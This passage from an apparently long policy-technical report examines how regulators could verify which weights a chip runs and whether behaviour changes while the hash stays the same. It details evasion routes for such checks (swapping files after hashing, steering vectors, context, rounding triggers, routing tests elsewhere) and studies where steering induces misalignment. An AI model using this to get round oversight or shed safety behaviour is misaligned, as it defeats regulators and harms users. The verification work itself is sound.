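| AFTUNE, by Jin and colleagues | Sampled blocks of a fine-tuning run follow from the declared data and settings, within a tolerance | 14 billion weights in the main tests | 11–28% more training time; 30 to 122 seconds to check a block |
| VeriLoRA, an earlier zero-knowledge system | One step of adapter training was correct | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds per step |
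| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | Committed weights get a stated score on data that the auditor chose | 13 billion weights, main operations only | 131 seconds to prove |
| Proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled pre-training steps followed the procedure published in advance | None yet; the design targets 405 billion weights | Estimated at 2–10% of the cost of training |

The proposal's overhead estimate seems too low. Most of the estimated overhead comes from making the arithmetic repeatable, which added 1.6 to 8.2 percent to training time for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also report that repeatable arithmetic slows the backward pass of attention, a central operation in language models, by 23 to 82 percent, depending on the length of the text. Splitting single layers across chips would add more overhead until someone writes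 special software for it.

They expect a working prototype within about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass at a useful scale. A fundamental obstacle there would mean rethinking the protocol. The design does not yet cover runs across several datacentres, models that use only part of their weights for each token, or reinforcement learning.

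## How can a chip prove which weights it is running?

A training record shows where a model came from, but enforcing a rule that a company must keep running an approved model requires only proof that the weights in use match the registered hash. The company can't prove this by sending in a hash, because it could hash the approved file and serve customers with a different one. Most designs therefore compute the hash inside protected hardware, which signs the result. Another method needs no special chips and compares a sample of the model's outputs with those of a trusted copy.

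### From a registered hash to a signed report

The protected hardware is a trusted execution environment, like the one AFTUNE uses for checking. Here it has to cover both the CPU and the GPU, because weights usually pass through the CPU on their way to the GPU. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's H100 has a corresponding mode that protects the GPU's memory and all data sent between the GPU and the CPU.

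With this hardware, the proof goes as follows:

1. The verifier registers the hash of the approved weights.
2. The prover starts a protected virtual machine, and the hardware keeps hashes of the system software that the machine starts with.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. A program inside the virtual machine loads the weights and hashes them.
5. The CPU signs a report that contains the startup hashes and a small field for the program's own data, where the program puts a hash covering the weights and the nonce. The GPU signs a separate report about itself.
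6. The verifier checks the signatures against Intel's and NVIDIA's certificates, confirms the nonce, and compares the hashes of the software and the weights with the approved ones.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed statement as

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(weights), nonce)

where sk is the hardware's private key. The nonce stops the prover from sending an old report. The hardware itself hashes only the system software, and a program hashes the weights. The weight hash is therefore only as reliable as that program, which is why the verifier has to check the software too.

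A nonce does not stop the prover from keeping one honest server and forwarding all the verifier's questions to it. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) close this gap by including the public key of the encrypted connection in the signed data, so the report is valid only for the machine at the other end of that connection. When they altered the data behind genuine reports in 18 ways, their verifier rejected every one.

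### Linking the weights to each answer

The Trusted Model Environment lets several parties ask a language model questions about private data without showing each other the data. Its software hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that hash in a signed statement about each answer. In a question-answering test, the signed statements added 0.07 to 0.13 percent to the running time. Duddu and He also tried creating a signing key inside the protected environment. The hardware attests to this key once, and signing later statements with it reduced the overhead by a factor of about 24.

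KNOX is a test environment in which regulators could examine AI agents before release. For every call to a model, it produces the signed statement

Sign(H(w, x, y), GPU report)

where w is the weights, x the input and y the output. A verifier who knows the registered hash can then confirm which model produced each answer. KNOX hashes the weights once per run, and the input and output at each call.

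It also links the records of a run in a chain:

c_i = H(c_(i−1) ‖ i ‖ m_i)

Here m_i is the hash of record i, and ‖ means joining end to end. Removing, changing or reordering a record changes the last value in the chain, so one hardware report on that value covers the whole run. The report takes about 4 milliseconds, and the total overhead, including the checks on the agent's behaviour, stayed below 1 percent in every test.

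This evidence covers only the answers the prover produces inside the protected environment, so ruling out other models running elsewhere still requires a full account of the prover's chips.

### How long it takes to hash a terabyte

Duddu and He measured 58 seconds to hash a model with 8 billion weights, 59 seconds for one with 7 billion and 65 seconds for one with 9 billion. If each weight takes up two bytes, the largest of these models fills 18 gigabytes, which gives a speed of about 0.28 gigabytes a second. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take

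1,000 / 0.28 ≈ 3,600 seconds

or about an hour. The figures for the smallest model give 70 minutes. Both are rough estimates, and the measuring software was written in Python, so faster code may be possible. An hour is only 0.14 percent of a month, which is acceptable for a server that runs continuously. It would be a nuisance for a company that starts extra servers whenever demand rises.

A Merkle tree shortens the wait because it lets several processes hash different parts of the model at once. Suppose the weights come in four pieces with hashes h₁ to h₄. The program hashes these in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

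h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The verifier only has to register the root. To prove that a chip holds the third piece, the prover hashes that piece and supplies h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier combines the new hash with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and checks that the result matches the registered root. Nobody has to load the other three pieces. Duddu and He use the same structure to cover many users' answers with one hardware report.

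The number of extra hashes grows very slowly with the number of pieces. If a terabyte of weights is split into 1,000 one-gigabyte pieces, proving one piece takes ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes. A model that size would need at least eight H200 GPUs. If eight processes each hashed an eighth of it at the speed above, they would finish in about seven and a half minutes.

The prover and verifier must agree in advance on the size and order of the pieces, because the same weights divided differently give a different root. Small pieces of a fixed size are better than one piece per chip because they let the developer move the model from eight chips to sixteen without registering it again.

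### The program checks one file and runs another

Software often checks a file's hash and then passes the file's location to another program, which opens the file again. If someone swaps the file in between, the program loads the wrong model even though the hash was correct. Li and colleagues tested this on TDX hardware with OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models. They replaced the weight file of a model with 0.6 billion weights just after the check.

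When OpenVINO reopened the file by its location, all 180 outputs changed. Li and colleagues also wrote a loader that reads the file into protected memory, hashes those bytes and builds the model directly from them. With this loader, all 180 outputs stayed the same. When they swapped the file before the check, the check caught the swap in all 24 trials.

A simpler solution is to make the files read-only. Li and colleagues put the software and the model in a read-only image, and all 24 attempts to write to it failed. Both ways of loading the model were then safe. The direct loader took 6.17 seconds to get the model ready and the ordinary one took 5.62 seconds, but the times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

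The model in this test was only about 400 megabytes. A terabyte of weights would be much harder to hold in protected CPU memory all at once. A Merkle tree could help with this too, since the program could read one piece, check it against the root and send the same bytes to the GPU before reading the next. Duddu and He describe a similar approach for private data that does not fit in memory, in which their system checks the data as it reads it.

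### The weights change after loading

KNOX and the Trusted Model Environment both hash the weights once, so their reports describe the weights as they were then. If the approved software can load new weights, or has a bug that lets someone overwrite them, later reports will still contain the old hash.

Li and colleagues deal with this by restricting the software. Their service loads one model and rejects any attempt to replace it. It runs without administrator rights, and the system blocks consoles, new kernel modules and tools that inspect running programs. The verifier relies on having read the code, so it does not need to hash the weights again.

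The program could hash the weights again, but it would have to read the copy in the GPU's memory, since the model uses that copy. Checking a random one-gigabyte piece would take less than four seconds, and if the prover had swapped in a different model, the first check would almost certainly reveal it. A small edit is harder to find. If it affects only one piece in 1,000, the verifier needs about 4,600 random checks for a 99 percent chance of catching it. That would take more than four hours, so hashing the whole model is quicker.

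### Converted weights have a different hash

Companies often quantise a model before deploying it, which means rounding its weights to a format with fewer bits. If a regulator registered a hash of the 16-bit weights, the hash of the 4-bit version will not match, and the regulator cannot tell from the hashes whether the company rounded the approved model or replaced it. Changing the file format can cause the same problem even if the weights stay the same.

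Li and colleagues' results show why it is hard to say whether a converted model is still the approved one. They ran the same model and adapter in 16-bit form on a GPU and in 4-bit form on a CPU. The two versions gave identical text for 310 of 400 dialogues and got 62 and 60 percent of the answers completely right, respectively, a difference that could be chance. The hardware and software also differed, so rounding may not explain all of the changes.

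The easiest solution is to register every version that the company plans to run. The approved files in Li and colleagues' system are the 4-bit ones. A protected environment could also convert the weights and sign a statement that a file with one hash produced a file with another. The verifier would then also have to approve the conversion program.

### The report covers the weights but not the code

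A program can load the registered weights, hash them correctly and then answer with another model. Even when the program does use the registered weights, its code determines how they affect the output. Li and colleagues loaded a genuine adapter but set its strength to zero. The adapter's file was correct, but in all 144 comparisons the output was the same as that of the base model alone. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also changes the model's input.

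The verifier needs a hash of everything that affects the output. Li and colleagues put the program, its libraries, the model and the tokenizer into the image that the machine measures at startup. They then tried to start the service with a modified program under its old name, and separately with changed startup settings. The verifier rejected both attempts before sending any secret data, and it accepted three unmodified startups.

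KNOX has a gap of this kind. For each task, it installs filters that limit which operating-system functions the agent can use. The hardware report covers the system software but not these filters, so the report alone cannot show that KNOX installed them, as Duddu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest adding a hash of the filters to the hardware's record.

A matching hash shows only that the code is the approved version, so somebody still has to read that code and decide whether it is acceptable. Developers update their inference software often, and each update needs a new approval.

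### Re-running a sample of outputs

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, check the outputs instead of the chip. Their method is meant to catch an attacker who takes over a company's server and smuggles out the weights by hiding them in ordinary answers, but it also detects a server running the wrong model.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software uses random numbers to choose among the likely ones. The random numbers come from a seed, so the same model with the same seed should choose the same tokens. One common method chooses the token i with the highest value of

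ℓ_i + T · G_i

where ℓ_i is the model's score for the token, G_i is random noise from the seed, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the text is.

The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and the model and code versions. A trusted server then picks some of the answers at random. Instead of generating each one again, it runs one forward pass over the prompt and the answer to get the scores at every position, adds the same noise that was used during generation, and checks whether each logged token has the highest score. Hardware utilisation is typically three to five times lower during ordinary generation than in such a pass, so re-checking 1 percent of the traffic would take well under 1 percent of the computation.

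Because of rounding errors, honest runs do not match exactly. In the experiments, these errors left the next token undetermined at only about 2 percent of positions. The server therefore estimates how likely each logged token is, given the seed and normal errors, and flags the unlikely ones. If it would accept k different tokens at some position, an attacker can hide at most log₂ k bits there. The same limit applies to a substituted model, which would have to produce nearly the same text as the registered model to go unnoticed.

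Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. With the largest model, an attacker could hide data in less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. They give the false-positive rate as below 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another, a difference that would matter across millions of answers. About 0.1 percent of honest tokens from the largest model got the worst possible score, so they added a second test based on how highly the model ranked the token.

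These experiments measured how much data an attacker could hide, so they do not show how quickly the method would detect a lightly fine-tuned model. A companion study that Rinberg and colleagues cite is more relevant to checking for registered weights. A similar test in that study distinguished a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

As with re-running training segments, the number of answers to check depends on how often the prover cheats. If 1 percent of answers are false, checking about 460 gives a 99 percent chance of drawing at least one false answer. For the same chance of drawing at least 100, to be surer of the pattern, the verifier needs 12,460 checks. If only one answer in 10,000 is false, the same chance of drawing even one takes about 46,000 checks.

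### What the logs must guarantee

The method fails if the log is false. A prover could leave some answers out, or log what the registered model would have said while sending the customer something else. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the log contains every message exactly as it left the datacentre and that nobody can alter it afterwards. They suggest having a trusted logging device sign a hash of each record and using Merkle trees to cover all the records and approved models. Other systems could keep copies of old hashes and periodically check that they are still in the trees.

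The prover must also be unable to choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. A prover who could try many seeds and keep the most convenient one would gain some control over the text without producing any suspicious tokens.

These conditions are reasonable for a company guarding against a hacker, the case Rinberg and colleagues had in mind. They are much harder to meet when the company itself is the suspect, since it normally runs the servers that write the log. A verifier would probably need its own device on the datacentre's outgoing connection, and some way to match the encrypted traffic there to the logged answers.

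### Both methods in one training run

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) shows how the two methods work when strangers own the chips. The project trained a model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning. Volunteers' computers around the world generated the attempts, and central computers updated the weights and sent out new versions.

Each volunteer's computer hashed the weights it had downloaded and discarded them if the hash was wrong. This check protected honest volunteers from penalties for using a damaged file. It proved nothing to the organisers, because it ran on a computer that the volunteer controlled.

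The organisers therefore checked the outputs as well. The volunteers' software saved a fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1 percent. A trusted computer then recalculated those values from the finished text, which was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, the check tolerates differences between GPUs but reliably detects quantised or altered models.

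Rinberg and colleagues object that a matching fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A cheat could write the text with a smaller model, then run the right one over it to get the fingerprints. *INTELLECT-2* uses a separate check for this trick. Text from a smaller model contains unusually many tokens to which the right model assigns very low probability. A check based on the seed is more direct, because the seed largely determines which token should come next.

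### Choosing between the two methods

| | Signed hash of the weights | Re-running logged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier needs | The registered hash and the chipmakers' certificates | A trusted server with the model, the code and the logs |
| Smallest change it can detect | A single bit of the hashed weights | A change that alters some of the sampled tokens |
| Who sees the weights | Only the prover's protected hardware | The trusted server as well |
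| Running cost | Under 1 percent in KNOX and the Trusted Model Environment, plus hashing at startup | One forward pass for each sampled answer |
| What the verifier has to trust | The hardware and the approved code | The logs, the seeds and the random choice of samples |

A signed hash suits a rule about registered weights better, because it is exact and the verifier does not need a copy of the model. But the proof depends entirely on the hardware's private key, which a skilled owner may be able to extract. Re-running outputs does not depend on that key, and it tests the weights and the code together, so it could expose a program that hashes one model and runs another. A verifier who can get reliable logs would benefit from using both methods, and could then sample fewer outputs.

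### What companies could buy in late 2026

Duddu and He noted in September 2026 that Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services all offer protected hardware that can run language models. They cite benchmarks in which running a model inside this hardware slowed it by less than 7 percent. Duddu and colleagues built KNOX on Intel CPUs and NVIDIA's H100, and expect it to work with AMD and Arm processors and with Blackwell, NVIDIA's newer generation of GPUs.

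On their own, these products do not prove which weights a chip is running. Their signed report covers the hardware and the system software. The researchers had to write extra software to hash the weights.

The tests also used small models. KNOX's largest model had 14 billion weights, those in the Trusted Model Environment had 7 to 9 billion, and Li and colleagues' model ran on a CPU alone. Duddu and He expect larger models to run across several connected GPUs. For a one-terabyte model, the verifier would need a report from each of at least eight GPUs, and assurance that the links between them are protected.

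Cloud machines may also fail a strict check for reasons unrelated to the weights. Under strict rules, Li and colleagues' verifier rejected every report it checked because the cloud platform they used reported that its security software was out of date. They had to loosen the rules to accept the platform.

The protected mode also rules out the plug-in snapshot recorder that Petrie and Aarne suggested. Until chipmakers build a recorder into the firmware, a verifier may have to choose between a signed hash of the declared weights and an independent copy of the chip's memory.

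## Can a model's behaviour change while its registered weights stay the same?

A matching hash shows that the approved weights are in the chip's memory. But a model's answer also depends on the text it reads, any numbers the software adds while the model runs, and how the software turns scores into words. An operator can change all of these without touching the weight file.

A model's behaviour can change by accident even when its weights stay the same. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models noticed worse answers. InfoQ (2025) reported that the company, which ran the service on three hardware platforms, had found three bugs in its infrastructure, routing logic and compilation pipelines. Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted Anthropic's statement that the problems "were due to infrastructure bugs alone", so a check of the weights would presumably have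 found nothing wrong.

### Adapters, vectors and context as weight changes

A layer of a network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

y = (W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

The chip can compute the right-hand side without altering W, so the hash of W stays the same. If the software instead adds BA to W beforehand and stores the sum, the output is the same apart from rounding, but nearly every number in the matrix changes, and so does the hash. Whether the hash reveals the change in behaviour therefore depends only on how the software arranges the arithmetic.

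If the layer is 4,096 numbers wide, W has 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter has a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, or 131,072 numbers in total, 0.78 percent as many as W. The share is smaller for a whole model, because developers often adapt only some of its matrices. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a rank-16 adapter for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about 9 billion weights. The adapter has 17.9 million numbers, 0.193 percent of the total, and would fill about 36 megabytes at two bytes each.

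An activation vector is a list of numbers that the software adds to a layer's output while the model runs, a technique known as steering. If the layer computes Wx + b, where b is a stored list of numbers called the bias, adding a vector v gives

Wx + b + v = Wx + (b + v)

which is what the layer would compute if someone had edited its bias. The two match exactly when the software adds v at every position in the text. In a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, one vector per layer comes to 131,072 numbers, as many as the rank-16 adapter for a single matrix.

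Context, meaning all the text that a model has in front of it, needs no added parameters at all. A transformer, the design behind current language models, alternates attention layers, which bring information from earlier text into each token, with feedforward layers, which process each token separately. Let a be the input that a feedforward layer receives for some token without the context, and a_C the input it receives with it. The layer's first matrix then computes Wa_C. It would give the same result from the input a if someone had changed W by

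ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², the edited matrix gives

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a_C − a) = Wa_C

Take W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], a = (1, 0) and a_C = (1, 1). With the context, the layer computes

Wa_C = (1 + 2, 3 + 4) = (3, 7)

Without the context, W(a_C − a) = W(0, 1) = (2, 4) and ‖a‖² = 1, so

ΔW = [[2, 0], [4, 0]]

W + ΔW = [[3, 2], [7, 4]]

and multiplying this by (1, 0) also gives (3, 7). A verifier who hashes W would see no change in the run that used context, although the layer's output is that of a different matrix.

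### How general the context result is

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) derived this formula for transformers in *Learning without training*. They assume that a is not zero and show that ΔW is the smallest edit (by the sum of its squared entries) that gives the rest of the network the same input. Real transformers also have skip connections, which add each layer's input back to its output, so an exact match requires changing a bias as well as W. Context therefore acts like a rank-1 adapter combined with an activation vector, both of which change with every token.

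The main limit of this result is that the edit depends on the token. Suppose the example contains a second token with input (1, 1), which the context leaves unchanged. The correct output for it is still W(1, 1) = (3, 7), but the edited matrix gives (5, 11). One fixed edit can't generally reproduce a context's effect on every token. Dherin and colleagues combined the edits for many queries into one approximate edit that carried over to new queries, but they tried this only on a one-layer transformer trained to solve linear regression problems.

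Several tests support the exact version. In a ten-layer transformer, also trained on linear regression, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the formula to any token position, any layer and the normalisation steps that real models use. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to the designs of current language models and tests it on Gemma 3 and Falcon. The researchers generated text from a prompt, then removed the prompt and recalculated the weight edits for each new token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the edited Gemma model always chose the same token as the original model with the prompt. In bfloat16 it agreed 87.5 percent of the time, and a more stable version of the formula raised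 this to 100 percent.

No chip computes ΔW in ordinary use. The theorem converts a context into weight edits, but it does not show that every edit training could make has a corresponding context. Experiments are needed to measure how far context, adapters and vectors can change a real model's behaviour.

### How far adapters change a model

Adapters come close to full fine-tuning on many tasks. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), they trail it by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples when both use the same training procedure. The gap is wider for code and mathematics. On Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, adapters of rank 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap for following instructions but not for absorbing new text.

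A low-rank adapter can change a matrix in only a few directions. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) analysed how full fine-tuning changed the weights of a 3-billion-weight model as it learned to follow multi-step travel procedures. The best possible rank-128 adapter would capture only 42.5 percent of those changes, measured by their squared size. This helps a verifier somewhat, since small files cannot carry every kind of new skill.

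Safety behaviour seems much easier to change. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes an adapter trained to make a 32-billion-weight model detect when someone was steering it. The adapter raised the model's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 1 percent to 23 percent, even though nobody was steering it at the time. Adapters can also unintentionally damage other abilities. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026), an adapter trained on school maths problems reduced the model's accuracy on harder mathematics to 44 percent of its original level.

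### How far activation vectors change a model

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of four small models and trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning on maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from 66 to 87 percent correct on school maths, the same as with full reinforcement learning. The base version went from 1 to 70 percent, compared with 76 percent with full reinforcement learning, though some of the rise probably came from learning to give answers in the required form. In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found that such vectors also work on other models from the same family.

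They take this as evidence that the reasoning skill was already in the frozen weights and the vectors only bring it out. If they are right, a regulator could test for hidden abilities by trying to draw them out with adapters and vectors before approving the weights. Approval would then set a rough upper limit on what small additions could achieve later. But this works only for abilities, because a small addition can remove a safety habit such as refusing dangerous requests.

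Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured that loss in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues obtained vectors from models fine-tuned in this way and added them to the original models' activations, leaving the weights unchanged. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that received a coherent, harmful answer.

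| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original weights plus activation vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In every case the vectors did more damage than the fine-tuning they came from, but the rates depend heavily on the settings. In a separate trial on the first model, the rate was 0.3 percent with weak vectors and 37.4 percent with stronger ones, and at the highest strength the model wrote nonsense. At the strength used for the table, that trial gave only 12.8 percent. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable rise. Making the vectors requires some earlier fine-tuning, but this can happen on other chips, so the chip that serves customers need never train anything.

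Vectors made for unrelated purposes can have similar side effects. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as openness or flattery and counted how often simple jailbreak prompts then got harmful answers. That rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the trait. Without a jailbreak prompt, the rate of harmful answers usually changed by less than 15 points, but steering one 14-billion-weight model towards self-awareness raised it from 4 to 42 percent.

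Li, Fastowski and colleagues traced most of this effect to how steering vectors align with an internal direction associated with refusing. Vectors that point away from that direction weaken refusal, and removing the part of the vector that lies along it reduced the effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports a method that preserves more of the model's safety while the vector still changes behaviour as intended. These fixes help an operator who wants to steer safely, but a dishonest one has no reason to apply them.

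### How far context changes a model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of bad financial or sports advice and then asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. Misaligned answers were 30 to 32 percentage points more common when the examples appeared as the assistant's earlier answers than when the same text appeared as reference documents, where the rate stayed below 1 percent. Asking the model to continue in the same style raised the rate for the financial documents to 68 percent.

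The effect varies between models. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 11 to 13 points, and several other leading and open-weight models showed none. In susceptible models, eight short answers had an effect comparable to that of the fine-tuning in Cao and colleagues' tests, although the two teams used different questions and models. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which long series of harmful dialogues overcame a model's refusals.

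A system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the start of a conversation, can also reduce misaligned answers. Liu and colleagues tested identical user messages with and without a system message that labelled the harmful text as untrusted evidence. A human rater sampled answers from the runs with the label and found none misaligned. If an operator deleted such a message, the weight hash would still match.

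Many assistants save notes from one conversation and load them into later ones, so something a model reads once can change its behaviour for months. *Beyond Training* lists this kind of persistent memory, along with tools and programs that call the model in a loop, among the additions that can turn a modest model into a powerful agent.

### Sampling, rounding and routing

To choose the next token, the software usually converts the model's scores ℓ into probabilities with

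p_i = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer, and the refusal scores 3 points higher. The harmful answer then has a 4.7 percent chance at a temperature of 1, 18 percent at 2, and 0.2 percent at 0.5. The software can also add a fixed number to the score of any token, which has the same effect as editing a bias in the last layer.

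More attempts also make a given output more likely. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. Likewise, a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts, which is useful whenever a program can recognise a correct answer. *Beyond Training* argues in its discussion of compute thresholds that repeated sampling and longer reasoning can make up for a smaller training run.

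Quantisation can also leave the hash intact if the software hashes the registered 16-bit weights before rounding them. With a rounding step of 0.25, for example, a weight of 0.12 becomes 0 and one of 0.13 becomes 0.25. A developer could in principle prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly once rounded.

Many large models are mixtures of experts. For each token, a small router network scores several feedforward blocks, called experts, and the chip runs only the highest-scoring few. The registered file includes the router's weights, but the software sets how many experts to run and can adjust their scores. If two experts score 2.1 and 2.0 and the software is set to run only one, adding 0.2 to the second score sends the token through the second expert's weights instead of the first's.

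### Models that update themselves

In test-time training, a model changes some of its own parameters as it reads. After each piece of text x_t, the chip takes a small training step:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η · ∇L(W_(t−1), x_t)

The developer usually limits these updates to one part of the model and freezes the rest. If the software writes the updates over registered weights, their hash stops matching after the first step, even when the operator is following the approved procedure. If it stores them separately, the hash of the frozen part stays valid while the model's behaviour changes, as it would with an adapter that changed during the conversation.

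Test-time training also blurs the definition of training, because the stored-weights test counts it only if the chip keeps the updates after the conversation.

Test-time training differs less from reading ordinary context than it seems to. Dherin and colleagues show that, in a simplified transformer with specially chosen weights, reading a set of examples has exactly the same effect as one step of gradient descent on them. In a small trained transformer, fine-tuning on the examples and reading them as context reduced the error in similar ways, and the weight changes from fine-tuning pointed in similar directions to the effective weight changes from context. A rule that bans test-time training but allows long prompts would therefore treat two methods differently even though their effects can be much the same.

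### Registering the whole configuration

The most direct remedy is to register everything that shapes the output, as well as the base weights. Li and colleagues, whose service runs one private adapter inside Intel's protected hardware, define the approved computation as

y = Generate(W₀, ΔW, x; θ), with ΔW = (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is the base model, r the adapter's rank, α a number that sets the adapter's strength, θ the tokenizer, number format and decoding settings, and x the user's input. The protected service took 0.94 percent longer than the same model running unprotected in the same environment, and the two produced identical tokens in all 400 test dialogues. The model was small and ran on a CPU, but the extra checks should not take much longer on larger systems once the files have loaded.

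A verifier could extend the list to cover the other ways of changing behaviour.

| What changes the behaviour | What the verifier would register | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | The adapter file and its strength | Whether the combination is safe |
| Activation vectors | The vectors, their strength, and the layers and positions where they apply | Whether the combination is safe |
| System prompt | The full text | How the model responds to users who argue against it |
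| Stored memory | The program that writes the notes, and perhaps a size limit | What the notes contain |
| Sampling | Temperature, score adjustments and the number of attempts | Users who repeat a request themselves |
| Quantisation and routing | The number format, rounding program and router settings | Behaviour that appears only after rounding, unless someone tests the rounded version |
| Test-time training | The starting values, the update rule and when the software resets them | The updated parameters |
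| User messages, documents and tool results | Nothing in advance | Everything they contain |

A company with 3 number formats, 20 adapters and 50 system prompts has 3,000 possible configurations, too many for a regulator to examine each one closely before approving it. Approving the parts separately is much less work, but parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. An approved configuration can also contain an honest mistake, like the bugs that affected Claude in 2025.

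### Treating each adapter as a model of its own

A regulator could require separate safety tests and approval for every pairing of a base model with an adapter. The experiments support this, since the adapter in *Steering Awareness* was tiny and made for an innocent purpose, yet it raised harmful compliance 23-fold. A threshold based on training computation would not catch such an adapter.

The rule would be hard to apply at scale. Li and colleagues describe serving systems that keep many adapters for one base model and switch between them from one request to the next. If the software can combine adapters, 20 of them allow more than a million subsets. The rule would also need a broad definition of an adapter. Activation vectors can come from simple averages of a model's internal values, without training, so a rule that covers only "trained parameters" would miss them. A better rule would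 cover any stored numbers that the software adds to the model's computation.

Even then, an operator could get a similar change in behaviour through text, which the rule would not touch.

### Limiting what a chip may load

The verifier can instead require software that loads only approved files and has no function for adding adapters, vectors or new weights. Li and colleagues' service, for example, accepts one fixed model and adapter. The software should also accept user input only as text or ordinary media. If it accepted the model's internal number format, a user could send trained vectors disguised as a prompt.

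This is the strongest of the remedies against adapters and vectors, but it would end the fine-tuning services that many companies sell, in which customers upload examples and get back an adapter. It also covers only machines that run the approved software, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can load whatever they like. *Beyond Training* finds that 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing inference already have a commercial technical basis, but rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

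### Testing the deployed system

A verifier can test a model's behaviour without knowing what has changed. It sends requests to the running service through the same route customers use and compares the answers with those of the approved model. Cao and colleagues argue that safety tests should cover the steering an operator deploys, because testing the weights alone would miss it.

But a test can miss behaviour that appears only in situations it doesn't include. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models whose developers had tried to remove emergent misalignment, for example by adding harmless training data. Standard tests found little wrong with them, but the bad behaviour returned when the test prompts contained cues from the original training. Context raises a similar problem. In Liu and colleagues' study, a tester who gave Gemini the harmful advice only as documents would have seen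 misaligned answers less than 1 percent of the time and missed the jump of about 30 points.

Small failure rates are also hard to rule out. If 1,000 independent tests produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, a service handling a million similar requests a day would give 3,000 harmful answers. The operator might also recognise the test requests and send them to a better-behaved configuration, so the verifier has to make its requests look like ordinary traffic.

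### Why nobody can freeze the context

A regulator can freeze the part of the context that the operator writes. It could register the system prompt and forbid stored memory, or require the service to erase its notes after each conversation. Users would lose some convenience, but the model would still be useful.

The rest of the context comes from users, and it has to vary for the model to answer new questions. Approving every permitted input in advance is impossible, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500,000 possible texts of 100,000 tokens, a length that current models can read. These models are also useful mostly because they can adapt to new text. A user who pastes in a company's style guide and asks for a letter changes the model's behaviour through context, by the same mechanism that Liu and colleagues used to make a model misbehave.

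The verifier can keep a record of the model's inputs and outputs. The KNOX test environment already signs a hash of every input together with the weights and the output, so an operator could not later deny what text the model had read. But the verifier would have to see the text itself to judge it, and *Beyond Training* warns that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. A regulator could wait until after an incident to ask for the records, which would protect most users' privacy but would not prevent the first harmful answer.

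## Can the chip's own report be trusted?

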